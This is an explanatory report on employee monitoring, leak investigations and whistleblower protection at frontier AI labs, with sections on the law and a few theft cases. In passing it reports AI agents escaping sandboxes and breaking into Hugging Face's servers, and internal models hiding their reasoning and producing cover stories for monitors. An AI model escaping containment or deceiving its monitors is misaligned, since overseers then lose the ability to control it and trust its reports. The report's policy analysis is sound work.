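# Employee monitoring, leak investigations and whistleblower protection at AI labs

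## Background: what AI labs protect and what employees may need to report

Frontier developers, or AI labs, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They monitor their staff's devices, files and messages to prevent theft and trace leaks. Here, a leak means any release of confidential company information that the company did not authorise, whatever the motive or recipient.

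The same staff build and test the models, so they are often the first to learn of a danger that regulators or the public would want to know about. A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work to a person or body able to act on it. Under certain conditions, the law protects whistleblowers from punishment for such a report, which is then called a protected disclosure. But reporting usually means passing on company information, and an employer may treat it as simply a leak. The conflict drew wide attention in October 2026, when OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers over mishandled information and the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

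### What a lab keeps secret

The most obvious secret is the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that encode its core capabilities. Weights are stored as a digital file, and anyone who obtains it can run the model and retrain it for other purposes without doing any research. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a long study of what it would take to protect weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes 38 distinct routes of attack and possible thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. The defender does have the advantage of being able to keep the file on a small number of guarded servers.

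Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike the weights of a single model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Applying it takes computers, data and engineers, so the most likely users are rival labs and states, though a thief without these resources could sell it to either.

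A training method may exist in code, internal documents and several people's heads, and some of the most valuable methods take only a few sentences to explain. Participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated such human routes as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill and funding. This largely explains why a lab's security team monitors people as well as servers.

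Infrastructure designs show how a lab arranges its computers, networks and access controls. A competitor could use them to learn how to train models more cheaply, and an intruder could use them to find their way around the lab's systems. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) notes that some of the information at issue in the OpenAI dismissals reportedly concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure.

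Labs also protect their plans and unreleased models, which interest competitors, investors and journalists. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used an internal "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The same information would have been a leak if an employee had shared it without permission a month earlier.

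User data differs somewhat from the other information labs protect, because releasing it would mostly harm users. People type medical questions, source code and business plans into chatbots, and blackmailers or foreign intelligence services would want to read these conversations. A whistleblower will rarely have a good reason to take them.

A company's wish for secrecy is most likely to conflict with the public's interest over records of safety incidents. Regulators, reporters, rival labs and the organisations harmed by an incident all want these records. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took over a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers made it public. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure, according to Nolan. In September 2026 it was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting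 serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### What employees can see that outsiders cannot

Employees may need to report a failed safety test. Labs test models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a model away from real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a sandbox and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes in their own internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Hugging Face might have raised the alarm even if OpenAI had said nothing. But when a failed test doesn't reach anyone else's computers, the only witnesses are people who work for the lab.

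The gap widens when a lab keeps its strongest models in-house, because outside researchers cannot probe them as they can released models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described internal models far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their accounts. Some of them probably spoke without permission, in which case part of what the public knows about these models comes from leaks.

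Employees are also well placed to notice misleading public statements. Suppose a lab announces that its new model showed no dangerous hacking ability, but the internal report shows that the testers ran out of time before finishing. Only someone who has read both documents can see that the announcement is misleading.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives another example, a hypothetical employee who spots the security weakness behind the Hugging Face break-in before it happens and warns a government body. The employee might be unable to name any law the company had broken, because many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal.

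*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that in at least 90% of its cases, the whistleblower worked for the organisation at fault. This figure is a rough measure of how much exposing wrongdoing depends on insiders. It is high partly because people mostly use the word "whistleblower" for insiders, and it leaves out wrongdoing that auditors or victims uncovered.

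Employees can raise concerns without disclosing secrets. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, 2026). But a regulator can check very little in a general opinion like that. An employee with a specific concern, such as one about a particular test of a model, will be tempted to give the regulator the confidential document that supports it.

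### At-will employment, trade secrets and NDAs

Three ordinary features of American working life decide how much that employee risks.

Employment is at will in nearly all of the United States, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Either side can end it at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid or for no reason. A lab can therefore dismiss someone it suspects of leaking without proving it, unless a contract or a statute, such as a whistleblower protection law, forbids the dismissal.

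A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights, training methods and infrastructure designs can qualify. A company that lets this information circulate freely may lose the legal protection, so it has a legal reason to restrict and log access.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. It commonly covers much more than trade secrets and continues after the job ends. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the US Government Accountability Office that broad NDAs discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

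### The copied evaluation report

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at an AI lab has access to an internal evaluation report on a new model's safety tests. The body records that the model escaped its sandbox in 4 of 50 attempts, and an appendix gives the exact instructions and software tools that produced the escapes. The researcher believes managers have downplayed the result, so they copy the report to a laptop and send it to someone outside the company.

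The lab's security log now records the account name, the time, the file's name and size, its "confidential" label and the external address it was sent to. If that address is a personal e-mail account, the recipient might work for a competitor that is paying for the document, or might be a reporter, a member of an AI safety organisation or an official at a regulator. The log entry would look the same in all four cases. An official address would identify the regulator, but a rule that flags any confidential file sent outside the lab would still raise the same alarm.

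The entry doesn't show why the researcher acted or whether the researcher's belief about the managers was reasonable. It may not even show whether the researcher had permission, since labs sometimes share material with outside evaluators. Nolan reports, for instance, that OpenAI gave the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face break-in.

But the consequences differ greatly depending on the recipient. The competitor learns where a rival's model is weak and how the rival tests it. The reporter may publish. The safety organisation can judge whether the result is alarming but cannot order the lab to do anything, while a regulator may be able to demand the rest of the file. Legal protection can also depend on the recipient. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI as saying that California generally protects reports to the government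 or inside the company, but not reports to private third parties or the press.

The lab has to investigate further to find out which situation it faces, perhaps by reading the researcher's messages or questioning colleagues. If the recipient was a regulator, the lab will have investigated a whistleblower before it knew the researcher was one. This ambiguity underlies the conflict between security and reporting at AI labs.

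### The case for strict security

A lab can apply its safeguards only to models that it controls. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals and use it for any purpose, and the lab cannot get the file back. Stolen methods can be dangerous too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap and simple enough for a small team to apply to models that anyone can download. The researcher in the constructed case may have excellent motives and still send the appendix to someone whose computer is poorly protected. One employee also can't easily judge how much a document would add to what an adversary already knows. And if good intentions excused a leak, thieves could claim them too. On this argument, the rule has to apply to the act of sending, and the lab has to enforce it before anyone has established the motive.

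The argument is strongest for weights and for methods that make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. It is much weaker for a record that a test failed, which helps nobody build a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves take no position on which methods deserve protection, and they say the effect on society of spreading general improvements is contested. Strict security is also burdensome, since the top two of their five security levels involve measures such as government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

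### The case for protected reporting

The opposing argument starts from the fact that AI labs hold information outsiders lack. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), 13 current and former lab employees wrote that the companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. At the time, the companies had only weak duties to share that knowledge with governments and none to share it with civil society. Legislators have since begun to act, but regulators still cannot ask about a test they don't know exists. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that intellectual property rights often keep crucial information hidden, and that whistleblowing has worked well in other fields where outsiders know far less than insiders.

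Without protection, employees can be expected to stay silent about misconduct. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) observes that misconduct is hard to see from outside and that insiders may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American law generally protects public employees better than private-sector employees, although private companies build most frontier AI models.

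In their open letter, Hilton and colleagues accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, that a report should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. They claimed the freedom to go public only where no such process exists or it has failed. A company will object that this leaves the employee to judge both whether the process is adequate and how much disclosure is necessary.

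For some material, the case for secrecy and the case for disclosure hardly conflict. An employee can show that a test failed without disclosing the model's weights, and the researcher could have sent the body of the evaluation report without the appendix. The conflict returns if the regulator wants to check the finding, because the appendix contains the instructions for reproducing the escapes.

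## How AI labs monitor employees and their devices

The alarm in the case of the copied evaluation report came from standing monitoring, which automatically records what everyone with a company account or device does. The company sets the rules in advance and can apply them without suspecting anyone. An investigation of a named employee begins when someone at the company decides to examine what that person did. It usually goes much further than monitoring and includes reading messages and interviewing colleagues.

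Routine monitoring and investigations of individual employees draw on the same records. If a lab keeps its logs for a year, it can review a researcher's activity from the twelve months before it first suspected them. How long the lab keeps its records therefore matters about as much as what it records. Leak investigations, which try to find out who released particular information, fall somewhere between the two because they often start from a news article, and the company has no named suspect until it has narrowed down who had access.

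### One file's route through the system

Most of the tools are ordinary corporate security products. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic described many of them as standard practice at other companies. The tools work roughly in the order below, although a real system runs several stages at once.

The lab first labels its data. An author picks a level such as "internal" or "confidential", or a program assigns one after scanning the text, and the label partly determines who can open the file. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan that described several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, covering training techniques as well as weights. If the evaluation team in the constructed case uses a template that marks every report "confidential", the software treats the record of the failed test and the appendix with the dangerous instructions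 the same way, because the label covers the whole file.

Device management software on employees' laptops installs updates, enforces encryption and lets the company lock or erase a lost machine. Endpoint detection and response software records which programs run, which files they touch and which outside computers they contact, so it registers when a researcher copies a report from a shared drive. Some labs also allow only approved programs to run.

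The researcher then attaches the report to an e-mail, and the rules on outgoing traffic apply. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software detects or blocks the movement of sensitive data out of an organisation's systems. It can recognise a file by its label, by a pattern in the text such as the format of a credit card number, or by comparing the content with stored fingerprints of known documents. The company chooses whether the software logs a matching message and lets it go, asks the sender for a reason, or stops it. Because most web traffic is encrypted, some companies install their own certificate on work laptops, which lets their equipment decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again.

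The servers also keep access logs. The shared drive's log shows that the researcher opened the report on Monday and Thursday, and other logs show when the researcher signed in and which doors their badge opened. A central system gathers these records so that staff can search them together.

Behaviour analytics then scores how far a user's activity departs from that person's or a group's normal pattern. Suppose the researcher usually opens about 10 evaluation files a week, with a standard deviation (the typical week-to-week variation) of 3. In the week before the transfer, they open 25 to check whether managers had played down the result, which is (25 − 10) / 3 = 5 standard deviations above normal. The software adds points for the label and for an outside address that nobody on the team has written to before, and the account rises to the top of the list. Commercial products apply the same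 idea with more elaborate statistics. Someone finishing a review before a deadline might get the same score as a thief collecting documents.

A human analyst now looks at the alert. Anthropic's 2024 plan included written playbooks for handling alerts and a casebook for managing incidents. The analyst might find that the address belongs to a contracted evaluator and close the alert within minutes. Otherwise, the obvious step is to ask the researcher's manager whether anyone approved the transfer. That works well for most alerts, but it is a poor check here because the manager may be the person the report is about.

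If nobody can explain the transfer, the analyst opens a case on the researcher. Lawyers and personnel staff may join, someone sets the company's systems to preserve the researcher's data, and the investigators may ask to read messages. Until this point, software has treated the researcher like everyone else. Now people are making decisions about one colleague, and those decisions can lead to a system built to catch thieves being used against a whistleblower.

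### What is known about named developers

There is little public information about how AI labs monitor employees and their devices. Security teams have good reasons not to publish their methods, so most of what outsiders know about particular labs comes from unnamed employees or leaked memos.

The main account of these practices at OpenAI is a July 2025 Financial Times article that relied on people close to the company. The three other reports cited here all draw on it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had adopted "tenting", which limits information about a project to team members cleared for it, and had introduced fingerprint scans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, only colleagues with access could discuss the o1 model while it was in development. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also reports stricter vetting of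 staff, and that the changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The Financial Times also described a policy of blocking internet connections unless someone had explicitly approved them.

OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and were not a response to a specific incident. In its paper on security for government partnerships, OpenAI promises to keep investing in protection against insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access harms the organisation, deliberately or through carelessness. The paper does not confirm the fingerprint scans.

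Tenting seems to have left a good deal of OpenAI's work unrestricted. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with the company's practices, who said that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights. In August 2026 a senior executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. Staff had made the complaints, some of which dated from before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, so some employees want tighter security too.

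According to the same story, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing says the engineer had used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the filing is right, someone reconstructed those searches afterwards, which suggests that questions to an internal chatbot leave a record, much as opening files does. OpenAI has reportedly also used a version of ChatGPT to look for leakers, though this is closer to investigation than to routine monitoring.

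Anthropic has published more than the other labs. Its May 2025 report covered the security half of ASL-3, a set of safeguards the company had promised to adopt once its models became dangerous enough. Anyone who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The company also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. It also set up central logging, automatic alerts for unusual activity, and decoys that legitimate users have no reason to touch. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles.

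Some of these controls put whistleblowers at much less risk than others. Requiring a second person to approve access to model weights, or limiting bulk traffic from the servers that hold them, protects the lab's most dangerous asset without anyone reading employees' messages. Alerts for unusual activity are riskier for whistleblowers, because gathering evidence of a failed test is unusual and may trigger them.

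Anthropic described these measures itself, but it also said that outside auditors had examined the initial design. It is unclear how many of the controls remain unchanged. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company's security goals are now in a public roadmap and are not hard commitments. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers, but all full-time employees receive the complete version.

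In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its requirement for sharing unredacted risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with employees. The company previously had to share them with all staff who held regular clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy, according to the summary on Anthropic's website, requires sharing them with at least 200 employees. This is compartmentalisation rather than monitoring, and it may well reduce leaks, but it also allows the company to reduce the number of people who could notice that a public risk report omits something important.

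The known case of monitoring at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, concerns productivity. In July 2025 the company told the staff who train its Grok chatbot to install a tracking program called Hubstaff, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company’s Employees Under Surveillance*, which relied on Business Insider. Staff without a company computer had until 11 July to install it on their own. ITC.ua's *Elon Musk forced Grok developers to install software to track work activity* says that the program collects web addresses and tracks running applications, and that it can also record keystrokes and mouse movements and take screenshots. Neither article establishes which settings xAI used. After journalists asked about the terms, the company changed them and told staff that they could wait. It is unclear whether the requirement still applies in 2026.

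In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, according to a memo seen by Reuters and reported by Roytburg (2026) in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. Meta wanted examples of people using menus and shortcuts to train its models to do the same. The software covered a list of work applications and websites, and Meta said it would not use the data for anything else.

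Staff objected to the tracking. Meta's head of technology had told them that they could not opt out, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, and 1,500 of them had signed a petition by the time the company offered a button that paused tracking for 30 minutes at a time. heise online's *After protests* reported that Meta also promised to summarise activity instead of storing the exact words people typed, and said that only a few engineers could see the raw data. Stan (2026) reported on 23 June, in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, that Meta had suspended the programme later that month because it had left sensitive data exposed. An engineer had found that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The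 plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the programme was still suspended and that Meta had indicated participation would be optional if it returned.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Meta used the recordings to look for leakers. But keystrokes and screenshots are well suited to that purpose, and only the company's promise ruled it out. The exposure also shows that a lab that collects extensive records of staff activity has to protect them. Colleagues might have been able to read a complaint that an employee had drafted on a work computer.

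### Insider controls in security standards

Labs base these controls partly on outside advice. In a 2024 study of model weights, RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, authorise fewer people to access them, and set up insider threat programmes. These programmes combine technical monitoring with training, vetting and a way for staff to report worrying behaviour. The third of RAND's five security levels is the lowest designed to withstand insiders as well as organised criminals.

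Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only what the company calls basic insider risk, which comes from people who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process weights. It excludes sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it. These are the people best placed to steal the weights, although the rule requiring a second person's approval applies to them too. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

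Later rules mention insiders more often but give less detail. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires signatories to name the attackers their security should withstand, including insiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against transfer by "internal or external parties", but leaves the choice of controls to the developer. The top levels of the 2026 sequel to the RAND study are far stricter.

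A lab has to monitor its staff to some extent to meet such standards. But the standards mainly address access to weights and, in the sequel, to valuable methods, so they give a lab little reason to record every keystroke.

### What American law allows

Federal law restricts monitoring mainly through two statutes, and both still allow employers to monitor a great deal. The Wiretap Act of 1968, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986, forbids intercepting a message in transit unless one party to the communication consents. Employers usually obtain that consent through a policy that staff accept when they are hired or a notice at login.

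An employee's consent to monitoring has limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a saleswoman had agreed to let her employer monitor her sales calls, but a supervisor listened to a personal call about another job. A federal appeals court held that her consent did not cover personal calls, except for as long as the supervisor needed to determine whether a call was personal. A lab that tells staff it scans outgoing files has therefore not clearly obtained their consent to record conversations.

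The Stored Communications Act, also from 1986, forbids unauthorised access to messages held by a communications service. It exempts the service's provider, so a company can generally read mail on its own system. That exemption does not let it read an employee's private account. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court in New York found that an employer violated the Act by opening a former employee's personal e-mail with login details left on a work computer.

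In California, a company that records a confidential phone call needs the consent of everyone on the line. An employee's agreement to the lab's computer policy does not provide consent for a regulator or lawyer on the call. Since 2023 the state's consumer privacy law has also covered employees in full. Large employers must tell them, at or before the time of collection, what kinds of personal information they gather, why, and how long they keep it. Employees can ask for a copy of their information. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require a risk assessment when a company uses automated processing to infer things such as an employee's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, which seems to describe behaviour analytics fairly well.

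These rules mostly require labs to tell employees about monitoring. An employee who objects can complain or leave, but usually cannot make the lab stop. Federal labour law goes further by forbidding employers to spy on non-managerial staff who are organising together over working conditions. This probably covers a petition like the one at Meta, but is less likely to cover a lone researcher who writes to a regulator about a failed safety test.

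### Europe and the Bărbulescu factors

European law requires employers to justify monitoring their staff. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for handling personal data, must collect no more than its purpose requires, and may not freely reuse the data for something else. Regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as a basis, since few people can safely refuse their employer. Companies therefore tend to rely on a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against the employee's privacy. In December 2024 the French regulator fined a real estate company €40,000, partly for using software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and measured their inactivity.

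The leading human rights case on workplace monitoring concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in Romania who had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the employer recorded his messages on the account for about a week and confronted him with 45 pages of transcript, including intimate messages to his fiancée. It then dismissed him for breaking a ban on personal use. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that those courts had failed to protect his right to private life and correspondence.

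*Bărbulescu v. Romania* tells national courts to consider six things:

1. whether the employer gave clear notice, in advance, that it might monitor communications and how;
2. how far the monitoring went, including whether it captured only the flow of messages or their content, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
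4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
5. what the monitoring led to for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the stated purpose;
6. whether there were adequate safeguards, above all against reading content without prior notice.

The judgment binds states, whose courts apply it to private employers. These states include the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. No single factor is decisive. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket because the employer reasonably suspected serious theft and had limited the filming.

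On these factors, a court would probably accept a log of file names and recipients that the lab has told its staff about. Recording everyone's keystrokes would be hard to defend as a security measure, because a lab can protect its weights by less intrusive means. Reading the researcher's messages after the alert falls between the two. The lab would have a specific reason, but a court would ask whether it first tried something less intrusive, such as finding out who owned the outside address.

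### A personal phone with a work profile

Many employees read work messages on their own phones. An Android work profile, which has a close equivalent on iPhones, keeps the employer's apps and data separate from the employee's. The company can manage and erase the work apps and data. On a phone the employee owns, the company normally cannot see personal photos, messages or apps, though it may see the phone's model and software version. Traffic that passes through the office network or a company connection can still appear in the network's logs.

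The law broadly follows the same boundary. In the United States, the employee's consent and the exemption for service providers cover the work account but not a private one. California also bars employers from demanding the login details of personal accounts, including e-mail and text messages, but an employer may ask for personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Once the analyst has opened a case, the lab may therefore ask the researcher for messages that standing monitoring could not reach. The researcher can refuse, but an at-will employer can usually dismiss them for it.

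In Europe, the separation also helps the employer, because it is good evidence that the company chose a less intrusive method. The employer would need a separate reason to demand a search of the private side. The xAI order would have been hard to justify in Europe because it put tracking software on employees' own computers.

### A message to a lawyer from a work laptop

An employee who is considering reporting something may want to ask a lawyer first. Conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged, which means nobody can use them in court or force either side to disclose them. The privilege depends on confidentiality, and American courts have disagreed about how confidential these conversations are when the employee has them on an employer's computer.

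In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Company* (2011), an employee e-mailed her lawyer from her company account. Company policy banned personal use and warned that the company might inspect messages. A California appeals court held that the e-mails were not privileged, comparing them to a consultation held in a loud voice in the employer's conference room with the door open. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that an employee's e-mails to her lawyer were privileged, even though her employer had recovered copies that her company laptop saved automatically. She had sent them from a private, password-protected webmail account.

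Whether an employee uses a work or personal account therefore seems to matter more than who owns the laptop, although the wording of the company's policy also matters and the New Jersey decision does not bind courts in California. Ongoing monitoring makes this distinction less useful in practice, because software that takes screenshots or records keystrokes captures the text on the laptop whichever account the employee uses. A court may later stop the company from using the message, but by then someone in security may have read that a colleague is asking about whistleblower protection.

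European courts would start from stronger protection for messages between employees and their lawyers, since the European Court of Human Rights gives such correspondence special weight. A lab would need a very serious reason to read one of these messages deliberately. Software that records everything captures them without anyone deciding to, so the lab has to set safeguards beforehand by limiting what it collects and who may open it.

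## Insider threats and whistleblowers: telling them apart

Insider threat programmes look for the few employees, among thousands, who might do serious damage. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises American companies on security, defines an insider threat to include harm to an organisation's mission as well as to its people, information or systems. The CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University has studied insider crime for more than twenty years, and its definition includes any act that "could negatively affect the organization".

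CERT's wording, read literally, covers whistleblowers. If an employee tells a regulator that a lab hid a failed safety test, the lab may be fined, have to delay a release and lose some customers. A programme that counts those losses as harm will treat the employee as a threat even if the law protects the report. A programme limited to theft, sabotage and unlawful disclosure would not do so on paper, but in practice it has to rely on warning signs, which rarely show what an employee intends.

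### Warning signs that fit both

Thieves and whistleblowers both download unusual numbers of files, thieves to sell them or take them to a new job, and whistleblowers because a regulator will want evidence. Counting files therefore does not distinguish between them. The researcher who copied the evaluation report scored five standard deviations above normal because they were gathering evidence.

Signs of grievance can also point to either a whistleblower or an insider threat. Shaw and Sellers (2015), two specialists in insider risk, described a "critical path" on which a person under stress begins to behave worryingly and the organisation makes things worse by responding badly. Someone whose manager has twice dismissed a safety concern may be angry, argue in meetings and stop trusting the company. A security team would see much the same behaviour in an engineer who felt cheated of a promotion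 and planned to take revenge.

Thieves contact rivals or foreign officials, while whistleblowers contact lawyers, journalists and regulators. Both may switch to encrypted apps, because a whistleblower who expects punishment has good reason to hide. Plans to resign are a strong warning sign of theft. CERT's researchers found that most employees in their intellectual property cases took material within about a month of leaving. But people also resign because they think their employer is doing something dangerous, and they may collect evidence before they lose access.

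Some signs distinguish insider threats from whistleblowers better than others. Model weights are of almost no use in a safety report, so an attempt to copy them points strongly to theft. So does a secret job with a competitor or an unexplained payment. Once the lab knows who received a file, the recipient is often the best clue.

### Three cases of theft or alleged spying

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 and, prosecutors said, uploaded them to a personal cloud account (Help Net Security, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*). According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. In 2023 he founded a company in China that proposed to train large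 AI models (Business Today, 2026). When Google noticed further uploads that December and questioned him, he said he wanted evidence of his work there. He resigned later that month.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the trade secret convictions stand. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade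 secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot before leaving for a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed the second suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported that the judge did not let xAI amend its complaint again. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

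In the third case, federal agents arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan in October 2026. OpenAI staff had found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room, according to *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026). The complaint alleges that Alfozan returned to the room five days later and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a second recorder in his bag that day. Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026). His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", as reported in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026).

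Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and faces trial on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. On 24 November a magistrate judge granted him release on a $1 million bond and said the government had no "spy story" at that point, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked to have him returned to custody, citing his contacts with Saudi officials. They were due to argue the request in court on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

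The threat is therefore real, although only Ding's case has produced a conviction, and the judge thought little of his skill. His first uploads lasted about eleven months, apparently without Google noticing. His Chinese company was much better evidence of theft than any count of downloads, because a whistleblower doesn't need a company that could use the files.

### How many whistleblowers would the software flag?

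Even good monitoring software will flag many people who are not thieves, because thieves are rare. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 plan to steal something and 25 are preparing reports to a regulator. Its software flags 80% of the thieves, 40% of the whistleblowers and 1% of everyone else.

| Group | Staff | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning theft | 5 | 80% | 4 |
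| Preparing a report | 25 | 40% | 10 |
| Everyone else | 4,970 | 1% | about 50 |

The software flags about 64 people, and 4 of them, or roughly 6%, are thieves. The flags are still useful to the security team, because a randomly chosen employee has only a 0.1% chance of being a thief. But if the lab investigates all 64, it will investigate 10 whistleblowers to find 4 thieves. A person preparing a report is 40 times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary colleague.

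These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the labs knows the real ones. The ratio of reporters to thieves among the people flagged depends on how many of each the lab has and how often the software flags each group. In this example, the ratio is (25 ÷ 5) × (40% ÷ 80%) = 2.5. If the lab instead had 25 thieves and 5 reporters, the software would flag 20 thieves and 2 reporters. A lab that expects determined attempts at theft by foreign states might think the second case is closer to the truth.

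The 40% figure is perhaps the least certain. It would be lower if most people reported from memory and higher if regulators expected documents. A lab can influence it, for example by scoring access to model weights heavily and access to safety evaluations lightly.

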